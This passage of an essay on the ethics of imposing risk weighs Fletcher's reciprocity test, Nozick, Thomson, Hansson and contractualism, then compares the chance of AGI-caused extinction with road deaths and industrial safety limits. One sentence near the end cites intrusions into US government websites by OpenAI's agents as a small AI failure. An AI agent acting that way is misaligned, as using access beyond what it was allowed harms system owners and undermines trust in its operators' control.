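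If Hurd is right, a company that risks everyone's lives but harms nobody has wronged nobody, however large the risk was. Many readers will find that hard to believe. But the example of the safe depends on nobody knowing about the danger. People who know about a danger can lose something even if it never materialises, as cyclists do when they give up a convenient road because of the lorries. Hurd accepts that fear counts as harm, so her argument allows some complaints about risks that people know they face.

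The law doesn't entirely support Hurd either. In *Herskovits v. Group Health*, a 1983 Washington case, a doctor had failed to diagnose lung cancer early, which reduced the patient's chance of surviving five years. That chance was already below 50%, so it was hard to show that the doctor had probably caused the death. The court allowed liability anyway. Hurd says only Fletcher's theory seems able to justify the result, and she counts this against the decision. The patient had died, however, so the case is not a pure example of liability for a risk that never materialized.

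### Two causes of every accident

An economist might object that it makes no sense to ask which party endangers the other. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harm is "a problem of a reciprocal nature", in a passage that Geistfeld quotes. A lorry can hit a cyclist only if both are on the road, and keeping lorries off the road to protect the cyclist imposes a loss on the haulier, so the law has to choose which of them may harm the other. Geistfeld describes how conventional economic analysis treats a driver who injures a pedestrian as one of two parties to an interaction in which one got hurt. On this view, making the driver pay only moves the loss to a different person, so the sensible aim is to choose the rule that minimises the total cost of future accidents and of preventing them.

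Coase and Fletcher use "reciprocal" in different senses. For Coase every accident is reciprocal, because it takes two parties to have one. The miner below the reservoir partly causes the flood damage by having a mine there. Fletcher's sense requires each party to endanger the other, and the miner does not endanger the reservoir's owner. The mine exposes the owner to the risk of a large bill only if the law already makes the owner pay, so that risk can't help to decide whether the law should.

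Coase's point does expose an assumption in Fletcher's theory, though. The lorry's threat to the cyclist counts against the haulier only if the cyclist's safety matters more than the haulier's freedom to use the road. Geistfeld explains that rights-based theories of tort give security this priority, whereas conventional economic analysis treats both interests as costs to be minimised together. Fletcher's theory is firmly rights-based. A reader who rejects the priority of security has no reason to care whether a risk is one-sided.

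### Who could have avoided the risk, and who benefits

One can accept that priority and still reject Fletcher's test. Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, looks for a moral basis for the test in fairness, causation and standing (a person's entitlement to complain), and finds none of them compelling. He argues that two other considerations override nonreciprocity: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and how the activity's benefits are distributed. He concludes that nonreciprocity should be dropped as a basis for liability.

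How easily each side can avoid a risk could also matter morally. Suppose a quarry in empty country blasts at fixed times and puts up warning signs at a safe distance. A camper reads the signs, pitches a tent between them and the quarry despite having miles of other ground to choose from, and is hit by a stone from a blast. The camper was no danger to the quarry, so the risk was nonreciprocal. But the camper could have avoided it by walking for ten minutes, while the quarry would have had to close. Many people would think the camper should bear at least part of the loss.

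To see why benefits might matter, imagine a charity that runs a reservoir above a village and supplies the villagers with water at cost. The reservoir bursts through no one's fault and floods one house. The villagers never endangered the charity, but they received all the benefit of the reservoir. It is hard to see why the charity should pay for the damage with money it raised for something else.

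In his 2023 book, *Wrongs, Harms and Compensation*, Slavny combines the two considerations into one ground for a duty to compensate. The duty can fall on a party who benefits most from the harmful conduct and could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. A haulage company often meets both conditions when one of its lorries injures a cyclist, so Slavny and Fletcher would often agree about who should pay.

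Cases like the quarry and the charity show that one-sidedness can be outweighed, but not that it has no weight. To test whether it has any, we would have to hold the other two considerations fixed. Suppose two reservoir owners earn the same profit and could prevent a flood at the same cost. The first floods a neighbour who has a similar reservoir and could have flooded him just as easily, and the second floods a neighbour who has none. The second neighbour seems to have the stronger complaint. A follower of Slavny could reply that the benefits still differ, because the first neighbour also profited from being free to keep a dangerous reservoir. Perhaps reciprocity matters only because people who impose equal risks on each other usually get similar benefits from being allowed to do so.

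### Keating on burdens and benefits

Gregory Keating, a legal scholar influenced by Rawls, develops that thought into a theory. In *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, Keating (1997) argues that those who benefit from a risky activity should bear the cost of the injuries it inevitably causes. A trucking company knows that over enough miles some of its trucks will injure people, even if every driver is careful. It can pay for those injuries and recover the money through its prices, so that everyone who gains from cheap freight shares the cost. In *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, Keating (2000) describes this as a question of distributive justice, about how to divide the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly.

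Zipursky (2004), in *Rawls in Tort Theory*, explains why Keating thinks it unfair to leave the loss with the victim. Chance largely determines which of the people exposed to a danger gets hurt, and the injury can be devastating. Savings spread over thousands of other people do nothing to offset that person's loss. Keating would therefore spread the cost even if that made the system less efficient.

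Fletcher did not count loss-spreading as a reason for tort liability, because he thought liability must depend on what people have done. Keating agrees with this but believes his own principle meets the requirement, since the company created the danger and profited from it. In Keating's later work, as the legal scholar Steel describes it, the fault is conditional, in that the company may run its lorries only if it compensates the people they injure.

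The two theories give different results when careful drivers from two haulage companies collide and one of them is badly hurt. The companies endangered each other equally, so Fletcher would not require compensation. Keating's principle seems to require it, because such accidents are characteristic of haulage and the companies can spread the cost. Keating remarks that Fletcher's criterion does little to justify enterprise liability, and he finds Fletcher using it to defend only one example, the liability of manufacturers to injured bystanders. But he regards Fletcher as a predecessor, and his own principle keeps the objection to making a few people suffer for everyone else's convenience.

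Keating does not think the benefits of a dangerous activity simply offset its harms, even when both fall on the same people. Slavny (2024) reports in *Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law* that Keating argues death and disability take away powers that people need whatever they want to do, while the value of a benefit depends on a person's plans. On this view, cyclists who buy goods delivered by lorry get something in return for the risk, but cheaper groceries do not make up for a crushed leg. The distribution of benefits helps to decide who should pay the injured cyclist, but a small share in the benefits doesn't remove the cyclist's claim.

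Keating's theory is also limited because it assumes that the injured are few enough, and the beneficiaries numerous enough, for the cost of injuries to be spread. That assumption fails for a catastrophe that would injure nearly everyone at once, because too few uninjured people would be left to share the cost.

### What is left of the test

Fletcher's test can't support fine distinctions. It gives no clear answer for a five to one ratio, or for two people who endanger each other in very different ways. The verdict is most reliable when it holds for every reasonable description of the activity, time period and way of weighing a small chance of death against a larger chance of injury. The verdict on the householder and the aircraft meets this standard, because the difference in degree would be enormous even if the householder created some risk to aircraft by flying a kite. The verdict on the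 lorry and the bicycle meets it over a single year if the cyclist never drives, but may not if the two people regularly change places.

The objections also make it hard to maintain that one-sidedness alone establishes a right to compensation, or that reciprocity alone defeats one. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that one-sidedness rules out a common reply. Someone accused of imposing a risk can often say, "You do the same to me." If the risk is one-sided, that is false, and the accused needs a different reply, for example that the victim agreed to the danger, could easily have avoided it or shared fully in the benefits. The haulier can't say "You do the same to me" to someone who only ever cycles, and would have to show that one of the other replies is true.

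## Philosophical accounts of when a risk to others is acceptable

The haulier can't justify driving near the cyclist by saying that she puts him at the same risk, so he needs some other justification. If she had a right that nobody ever raise her chance of being killed, only her consent would do, and lorries would have to stay off the roads. The same right would stop people cooking dinner, since every lit stove slightly raises the chance that a fire will kill the neighbours. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. But if people had rights only against harm and not against risk, a man who played Russian roulette on strangers would wrong only those he shot.

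*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, illustrates the problem with driving. Most people think it wrong to drive in a way that carries a 1 in 10 chance of hitting a pedestrian, but acceptable if the chance is 1 in a billion. It is tempting to look for a limit somewhere between the two. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, explains why it is hard to find one. Perhaps a risk violates someone's rights once its expected harm reaches a certain value. But in the natural-rights tradition that Nozick works in, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a penny is the limit, and a death again counts as a loss of $10 million, a one in a billion chance of killing someone already reaches it:

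1/1,000,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $0.01

With a higher limit, driving would be allowed, but so would stealing pennies.

A limit of this kind would also ignore people's reasons for imposing risks. Nozick points out that trains may endanger passers-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with one bullet and enough chambers. Society allows the trains and forbids the game because trains are useful.

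### Nozick on banning a risk or paying for it

Nozick thinks of a person's rights as a boundary that others may not normally cross without permission. When an act might cross that boundary, he thinks society could ban it, allow it if the agent compensates the people who are injured, or allow it if the agent compensates everyone who is endangered.

Fear is Nozick's main reason for banning some acts even when the agent is willing to pay for the damage. If you heard that someone had slipped, broken an arm and collected $2,000, you might think the money well worth the injury. But if a man told you that he might break your arm next month, and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would probably spend the month afraid. If he pays only the people he attacks, the others he frightened get nothing. Nozick would therefore ban acts that people fear even when they expect full compensation. He would not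 ban every act that lacks the victim's prior consent, because it can be impossible or very expensive to find out who the victims will be and ask them.

Many risks are too small to frighten anyone. Nozick thinks that paying everyone exposed to them would be fairest, but that working out all the payments would be enormously cumbersome. Paying only the injured is easier, and it has the same result as paying everyone exposed if they then pool the money for whoever gets hurt. Death is the hardest case, since the victim can't collect. Nozick suggests that people could sell, while alive, the right to the money their estates would receive if the risk killed them.

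Nozick is uneasy about letting people impose risks if they couldn't afford to compensate anyone they injured. But he is also uneasy about stopping them, because an epileptic, for example, might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. As a compromise, he argues that society may forbid some risky activities if those who gain safety compensate anyone the ban seriously disadvantages. They might owe the epileptic the cost of taxis, but a factory's neighbours owe nothing to a manufacturer they stop from using a very risky but efficient process.

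Fletcher's rule for nonreciprocal risks is the same as Nozick's policy of paying the injured. Nozick accepts that policy for some risks, but he also holds that potential victims may be able to have a frightening activity stopped and that they have a case for payment before anyone is hurt.

Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, objects that this abandons the idea of rights as boundaries. If only consent can make crossing a boundary permissible, an offer of money cannot. Warren would rely instead on the ordinary idea of an aggressive action. People may resist such an action, such as an armed robber's attempt to enter a home, without calculating probabilities. But he concedes in a footnote that this would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. His approach therefore may not solve the original problem,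 which was to explain what is wrong with endangering people without attacking them.

### Thomson's stove

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson offers a different solution in her essay "Imposing Risks". She imagines accidentally causing her neighbour's death by turning on her stove. She holds that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove, even though she ought not to have caused the death.

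The two views are hard to reconcile. Turning on the stove caused the death, so the only way to avoid causing it was to leave the stove off. The difficulty arises partly because Thomson judges the death by what actually happened, which the person lighting the stove could not have known. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek rejects this reliance on the actual facts. He would judge a risk by the evidence available to a reasonable person who had taken care to investigate. On that view, lighting an apparently sound stove is permissible, but someone who smells gas and lights it anyway can't plead ignorance.

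Thomson also distinguished infringing a right from violating it. If I use your boat without permission to save a drowning child, I infringe your property right, but most people would say I don't violate it. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) applies this distinction to risk. It holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others. People may impose a risk if a general ban on doing so would restrict their freedom too much, as a ban on cooking would. If a general permission would do too much damage to other people's well-being, each imposition needs a sufficient reason. This avoids paralysis without setting a numerical limit, though people will disagree about what counts as "too much".

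Russian roulette is a useful test of whether a risk can wrong someone it does not harm, because the chamber may be empty. If it is, Hurd would say that the target has suffered no wrong. But as Smith notes in discussing Thomson's essay, the target or a bystander would have been permitted to use even extreme force to prevent the act, and it can be right to punish it severely although nobody was hurt. Hurd can accept the punishment, but the permission to use force is easier to explain if the target has a right against the risk itself.

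If both neighbours in Thomson's stove example cook, Fletcher would call the risk reciprocal and deny damages after a faultless accident. But Thomson's claim that she ought not to have caused the death doesn't seem to depend on whether her neighbour also owned a stove.

### Charles Fried's risk pool

Charles Fried, an American legal philosopher, came closer to Fletcher in *An Anatomy of Values* (1970). As Nozick describes the proposal, people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, because they would prefer this to a ban on all such risks. I let you drive past my house if you let me drive past yours. The trade is necessary because people often can't pursue their own aims without endangering others.

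Fried and Fletcher both allow people to impose the ordinary risks of life on one another without payment. But Fletcher compares what people actually do, whereas Fried pools what they are permitted to do. If a careful driver hits someone who is free to drive but always walks, Fletcher would let the walker recover damages. Under Fried's account, the walker seems to have no special complaint, because he had the same permission to drive as everyone else.

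Nozick objects that the pool is unfair to children, because a child killed by a car has received no benefit comparable to the driver's. She gave up some safety for a permission she never lived to use. She is hardly compensated by the fact that every adult once faced the same danger, or that children who survive may later endanger other children. Nozick therefore thinks explicit payment for each risk would be fairer, if it were practical.

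### Hansson's equitable system

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson begins with a right not to be exposed to risk and then asks when other considerations override it. Under his criterion, others may expose a person to a risk only if the exposure is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage".

The criterion is a compromise between two simpler principles that *Risk Ethics* describes. Under a collectivist principle, a risk is acceptable if its benefits outweigh it, no matter who receives them, so a large enough gain to others could justify endangering one person. Under an individualist principle, only benefits to the exposed person count, so a few people who would not gain enough could block almost any project. Hansson requires the whole system of risks and benefits to be to each person's advantage, but not each separate risk. For example, a town could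 have both a chemical works and a bus depot, each dangerous mainly to its own neighbours, if the neighbours of each gained enough from the other and from the system as a whole.

Hansson's account permits some one-sided risks for which Fletcher would require compensation. A miner below a reservoir, for example, might get cheap water and a safer road in return, as part of a fair system in which the reservoir's owner bore other dangers. Hansson suggests that the system can also be required to remove, or compensate for, social inequalities caused by disease and disability.

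In other cases Hansson's criterion is stricter than Fletcher's test. In the valley of unlined reservoirs, Fletcher's test gives none of the mill owners a claim to damages. But a lining costs $20,000 a year and prevents $50,000 a year of expected flood damage, so all the owners would be better off if everyone installed one. A system that leaves the reservoirs unlined does not seem to work to anybody's advantage.

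Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, distinguishes three roles a person can have: being exposed to a risk, benefiting from it, and deciding whether to take it. The analyst works out who has which roles, looks for ethically troubling combinations, and then weighs matters such as individual benefits, rights and power. A smoker alone on a balcony has all three roles. The villagers who receive cheap water from a charity's reservoir are exposed and benefit, but they may have no say in how the charity maintains the dam. A test of reciprocity alone would miss the difference between villagers who voted for the dam and villagers who learned of it only once construction began. AGI developers have all three roles, while someone who never uses AI may only be exposed to the risk.

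### Contractualism

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Under this theory, people's objections count individually and can't be added together. Endörfer illustrates this with a choice between killing one man, Bob, and letting ten million people suffer slight discomfort. Killing Bob would be wrong because none of the ten million has an objection nearly as strong as his.

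Risk makes the comparison harder because contractualists disagree about how to weigh the objection of someone who might die. Ex ante contractualists reduce its weight in proportion to how unlikely the death is, while ex post contractualists give it full weight if somebody can be expected to die. Suikkanen notes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that Scanlon originally defended the ex post version. Later philosophers, including Aaron James and Johann Frick, have defended the ex ante one.

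James gives the example of ambulances, which are allowed to ignore traffic rules. They sometimes run people over, but each of us may one day need to reach a hospital quickly, so the exemption improves everyone's prospects. James thinks this is enough to justify it, and that we don't need to count the lives saved and lost overall. Endörfer replies that the count still matters, because we would surely reconsider the exemption if speeding ambulances were expected to kill more people than they saved.

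The two versions conflict more sharply in a case from Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. If a hazard is released over Florida, Bob Johnson will certainly lose a leg. If it is released over California, each of forty million people faces a small risk of death, and it is practically certain that one of them will die. Ex ante, Johnson has by far the strongest objection, because each Californian's risk is tiny, so the hazard should be released over California. Ex post, the Californian who dies has the strongest objection, so it should be released over Florida.

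Endörfer's main argument against the ex ante version is about compensation. In his flight-path example, full compensation for a severe injury would be $500,000, which at a one in a million risk has an expected value of 50 cents per resident. If the airlines instead offered everyone a dollar in advance, a resident who cared only about expected value would take it. If a farmer later lost his arm to a falling part, the airlines could say that they had already paid him. Endörfer calls this callous and, like Fletcher, would have the airlines pay the injured in full.

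Endörfer and Fletcher disagree about deaths. Because money can't compensate someone who has been killed, Endörfer would forbid a practice that can be expected to kill people, unless forbidding it would place a comparable burden on others. He accepts that this might mean moving flight paths away from houses. Fletcher would allow the flights and award damages for the death.

Barbara Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, doubts that any of these theories has replaced cost-benefit analysis. She argues that tort theorists who reject it have mostly discussed who should pay for wrongful acts. They either don't explain what makes a risky act wrongful, or use criteria that look like cost-benefit analysis under another name. She calls cost-benefit analysis "the only game in town" for deciding how much risk a useful activity may create. Her criticism fits Fletcher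 quite well, since he relies on social benefit to explain why a dangerous activity may continue.

It fits ex ante contractualism less well, though this partly reflects a weakness in the theory. If all the flights in Endörfer's example served a single passenger, ten people would be expected to suffer severe injuries for one person's convenience, and any sensible cost-benefit analysis would rule out the flights. But the passenger's objection to giving up air travel could be stronger than any one resident's objection to a one in a million risk. The flights would then be permissible if objections can't be added together.

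### Separate risks and shared risks

All the accounts so far leave out whether people's risks are independent or correlated, which matters a great deal for catastrophes. If a million people each face a one in a million chance of death, their risks could be independent, as if each person drew a ticket from a separate drum. Alternatively, a single draw could decide whether everyone lives or everyone dies.

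The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. With separate draws, the chance that nobody dies is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

so there is about a 63% chance of at least one death, but less than a one in a thousand chance of more than five. With the single draw, there is a 99.9999% chance that nobody dies and a 0.0001% chance that a million people do.

Someone who simply minimises expected deaths must be indifferent between two risks with the same expected deaths, even if one could kill far more people at once. Many people aren't indifferent, because they are especially anxious to avoid large disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty do. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so anyone who maximises expected utility and values each life equally has to choose the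 risk of killing fifty. Hansson thinks it can be morally reasonable to prefer the risk of killing one.

Ex ante contractualists have no obvious reason to distinguish a shared risk, in which everyone would die together, from separate risks to each person, since each person's prospects are the same. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that on this approach the strength of a person's claim to help depends largely on how much the help would improve their own prospects. Their claim is no stronger when everyone else would die too.

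The ex post version can give a stranger result, in which the objection to a risk that will probably kill someone counts in full but the objection to a risk that might kill everyone is discounted almost to nothing. Endörfer treats a harm as foreseeable when the chance that someone will suffer it is close to one, and says that this happens when each of *n* people has a chance of roughly 1/*n*. The separate draws are at that point, although the chance that someone dies is then 63%, which is not very close to one. (With ten million people, as in the flight-path example, it is above 99.99%.) The single draw falls far short, since the chance that anybody dies is one in a million. Endörfer leaves open how to discount in such cases, but this result seems the wrong way round if large disasters deserve extra caution.

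Some ex post contractualists would avoid this by treating risks alike whenever the expected losses are equal. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that they can't always do so. Suppose you must either fire a revolver once at someone, with one of its six chambers loaded, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. The expected deaths are equal, but Zameska says you should destroy the box, because contractualists owe a justification to actual people and the box may not contain one. The argument doesn't help with the million people, because all of them exist whichever way the draw is made.

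Fletcher's test also gives the same result for both draws. Either risk is nonreciprocal if an outsider imposes it on people who do nothing comparable in return. If each of the million people imposed the shared risk on the whole group once, the risk would be reciprocal, though everyone's chance of dying would rise to about 63%. Hansson could object that such a system works to nobody's advantage, whereas Fletcher's test would only rule out claims for compensation.

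The practical difference is greatest for compensation. Suppose the outsider owes $10 million for each death. The expected bill is $10 million in both cases. With separate draws, the actual bill will probably be between nothing and $30 million, which an insurer could cover. With the single draw, it will be either nothing or $10 trillion. The outsider could not then keep a promise to pay only the injured, as Nozick's policy requires, and must either pay everyone in advance or not hold the draw.

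## Driving and industrial hazards as comparisons for AGI risk

Societies already permit activities that are certain to kill somebody. Driving and heavy industry are useful comparisons for AGI because officials count driving deaths and have set written limits for heavy industry. Driving is also Fletcher's standard example of a reciprocal risk.

### Who dies on the roads

*Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (World Health Organization, 2026) reports 1.16 million road deaths in 2025. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, that is an average risk of roughly 1 in 7,000 a year. For the United States, *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 2026) estimates 36,640 deaths in 2025, or about 1 in 9,300 of some 342 million people.

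Driving is not a fully reciprocal risk, because many of the people it kills do not impose a similar risk on others. WHO says that more than half of the people killed on the roads were not in a car. Nearly a third were motorcyclists, who endanger other people, though less than lorry drivers do. Pedestrians and cyclists are clearer cases of one-sided risk. Down To Earth's *Road traffic deaths declined overall but those of cyclists and pedestrians rose* gives WHO's figures for 2021, when 274,000 pedestrians and 71,000 cyclists died. Together they made up about 29% of road deaths, and both numbers had risen over the decade.

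That 29% is only a rough measure of the one-sided part, because it includes some pedestrians who were also drivers and leaves out children who died as passengers. Road injuries are the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29, and the younger people in that range can't legally drive. Nozick's objection on behalf of children applies to them.

According to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), low- and middle-income countries have 92% of the world's road deaths but only around 60% of its vehicles. That works out to nearly eight times as many deaths per vehicle as in high-income countries. Many of the people killed in these poorer countries own no car, and the drivers who endanger them are mostly from the same country.

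Driving is therefore reciprocal among motorists and largely one-sided for everyone else, as Fletcher recognised. Anyone who compares AGI developers to drivers has to say whether the rest of the world is like the other drivers or like the pedestrians. Still, on these figures, societies allow a partly one-sided activity to kill hundreds of thousands of people who weren't driving. The fact that they allow these deaths doesn't settle whether they should. WHO's director-general calls all road deaths preventable and says that "none are acceptable".

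### Limits for industrial hazards

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. A risk in the bottom region is broadly acceptable. In the tolerable region between them, people put up with a risk for its benefits, and the operator must keep it as low as is reasonably practicable.

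The top region begins at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, whom an activity may endanger "in the wider interest of society". The broadly acceptable region covers risks below one in a million a year for both groups. HSE's account of these limits grew out of a document on nuclear power that HSE first issued in 1988 on the recommendation of a public inquiry.

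HSE calls an upper limit of this kind equity-based because it starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. This resembles Fletcher's right to equal security, except that HSE doesn't compare the risks the two sides impose on each other, so a chemical works would have to meet the limit even if its neighbour were another chemical works.

Most industries stay far below the limits, which HSE says "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438. In the late 1990s the public's yearly risk from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million. An activity that only just met the 1 in 10,000 limit would be much more dangerous than most of what HSE regulates.

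HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It took this figure from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE also believes that society finds some hazards unacceptable because their consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood".

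The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its limits by comparing reactors with the dangers people already faced. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes two numerical objectives adopted in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Later industry guidance translates these into annual risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer.

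The first figure is 200 times stricter than HSE's limit for the public, but the NRC meant it as a goal and said it should not be the sole basis for licensing a reactor. The NRC has not changed the policy statement since 1986, though the rules around it are still disputed. In *Part 53*, the Breakthrough Institute complains that the NRC's new licensing rule refers to the objectives without codifying them, and so doesn't clearly define "safe enough". Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the NRC also plans to drop the requirement to keep radiation as low as reasonably achievable.

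### Voluntary and involuntary risks

HSE tolerates ten times as much risk for workers as for the public. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He plotted the risks of various activities against their benefits, assuming that a society's accident records show what risks it is willing to accept.

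The data could hardly support such an exact ratio. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated Starr's analysis and found that his curve for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so he placed that point arbitrarily. When Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to his data, the voluntary and involuntary curves crossed, so the ratio between them depended on the level of benefit. They agreed that personal control and the chance to avoid a danger seem to matter, but called any numerical ratio speculative.

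Starr's method also treats the risks people lived with as risks they accepted, though they often had no say, and better data would not fix this. A village that tried and failed to close the chemical works next door would count as having accepted the danger. His finding is some evidence that people object more to dangers they did not choose, but we can't derive a limit for AGI from his factor of 1,000.

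### The arithmetic for AGI

Suppose that AGI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction over the next ten years. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance is

1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

or about 1%. Everyone would share this risk, so each living person would have about a 1 in 100 chance of dying in the catastrophe each year. That is roughly a hundred times HSE's limit for the public. The table repeats the calculation for lower probabilities.

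| Chance of extinction over ten years | Chance per year | Compared with HSE's public limit (1 in 10,000) | Compared with the world road risk (1 in 7,000) | Compared with "broadly acceptable" (1 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1 in 100 | 100 times | 70 times | 10,000 times |
| 1% | about 1 in 1,000 | 10 times | 7 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 10,000 | equal | 0.7 times | 100 times |

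HSE puts the background risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. At the highest estimate in the table, AGI would therefore double an average person's yearly chance of dying. At the lowest estimate, AGI would be slightly less dangerous to each person than the world's roads are now.

The road figures come from recorded deaths, whereas the probabilities of extinction are judgments, and estimates from people who work on AI differ by more than the hundredfold range in the table. The arithmetic can't determine which row is right, but anyone who claims that AGI would meet the standard for a British chemical works has to believe that the chance of extinction over ten years is no more than about 0.1%.

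A defender of AGI could object that yearly figures overstate its risk. HSE's limit applies every year for as long as a plant operates, while the danger from AGI might pass once people know how to build it safely. Someone exposed to a hazard at HSE's limit for seventy years would have about a 0.7% chance of dying from it. Compared with that lifetime risk, a 10% chance of extinction is about 14 times too high instead of 100 times, and a 1% chance is about 1.4 times too high. This correction is reasonable if the danger ends after ten years.

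The comparison is also too lenient because a limit on each person's risk doesn't account for how many people would die together. HSE has a criterion for accidents that kill 50 people, but it warns that this may not be valid even for a burst dam, let alone for extinction. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an event that killed 8.2 billion people would have to be rarer than about 1 in 800 billion a year. Nobody could show that a new technology was that safe. So either the criterion doesn't apply to extinction, or no one may risk extinction for ordinary benefits.

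AI companies don't work to limits of either kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts them with aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. Many also judge their systems by "marginal risk", the risk a system adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines. A company that uses its competitors' released systems as the baseline can always find that its own system adds little risk, even while the total risk rises. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that because society has never settled on a tolerance for AI risk, the logic of an arms race has been able to take its place.

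### Where the comparison breaks down

Even if the numbers matched, the two kinds of risk would differ in other ways that matter to fairness. An individual driver contributes almost nothing to the total. At NHTSA's rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year accounts for about one death every 7,600 years. If five AI companies equally shared the risk in the lowest row of the table, each would account for an expected 164,000 deaths a year, more than four times the number who die on American roads. People can disagree about how to divide the risk among competing companies, but no plausible division would make a company's share resemble a driver's.

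Road deaths are also predictable in total, because most crashes are independent of one another. In NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, the American total falls by between 1% and 7% each year from 2022 to 2025. Insurers can therefore set premiums that cover the claims, and an injured cyclist can usually collect from the driver's policy. In an extinction, the deaths would not be independent, and no insurer would be left to pay the claims. Nuclear power is an intermediate case, in which the law limits operators' liability.

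Societies can also learn from predictable losses. Starr wrote that society had reached its balances of benefit and risk "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". WHO recommends designing roads, vehicles and speed limits so that crashes are survivable, on the assumption that people will always make mistakes. Nuclear regulators have also learned from accidents. The NRC's advisory committee recommended numerical safety goals shortly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the 2011 Fukushima accident led the NRC to reconsider how it treats economic damage. Developers can learn in the same way from small AI failures, such as the intrusions into US government websites by OpenAI's agents. But no one could learn from an extinction, and small failures may be a poor guide to what a much more capable system would do.

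Deaths from car crashes and industrial accidents are permanent, but society can still act to prevent more of them. A town can lower its speed limit after a fatal crash. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 because HSE's predecessors found no control measure they trusted, and manufacturers used something else. An existential catastrophe would leave no such chance to recover, so a ban on AGI would have to come before it. HSE lists the fear of irreversibly harming future generations among the concerns for which regulators have no agreed weighting, so its framework offers little help in deciding how much this difference should count.

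People can also get further away from an industrial hazard. HSE advises planning authorities against most new housing where the yearly risk of death from a nearby chemical plant is above 10 in a million, and residents can sometimes move. Pedestrians have less choice, since hardly anyone can avoid roads, but they can keep off the busiest ones and campaign for a crossing. In this respect AGI is worse than even the most one-sided part of driving, the risk to pedestrians, because nobody could escape human extinction by living somewhere else.

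### The case for the comparison

The comparison works much better for lesser harms from AI. A faulty self-driving car or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice hurts only some people, usually leaves the company able to pay compensation, and leaves engineers with a fault they can fix. For these harms, society can probably use the methods it developed for cars and factories, including insurance, recalls and limits on each person's risk.

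Advocates of AGI can also point to technologies that people once feared and now accept. From 1865 British law required someone to walk ahead of a self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag. American courts have also become less strict about ground damage from aircraft. HSE gives the example of electricity, which carries a risk of death of about one in a million a year but heats homes and runs life-support machines, saving many more lives than it takes. AGI might also save more lives than it takes if it cured even a few common diseases. Cutting HSE's background risk of death, 1 in 100 a year, by a tenth would lower each person's yearly risk by 1 in 1,000, which equals the extinction risk in the middle row of the table.

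The fact that some feared technologies turned out well is a serious reason not to treat fear as evidence of danger. But a list of those technologies leaves out the ones that regulators banned, and it can't include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to make the list. Cars and aircraft also became acceptable gradually, as people saw how many deaths they caused and made them safer. Their record supports developing AI in stages, with time to correct mistakes, more than accepting a large risk at once.

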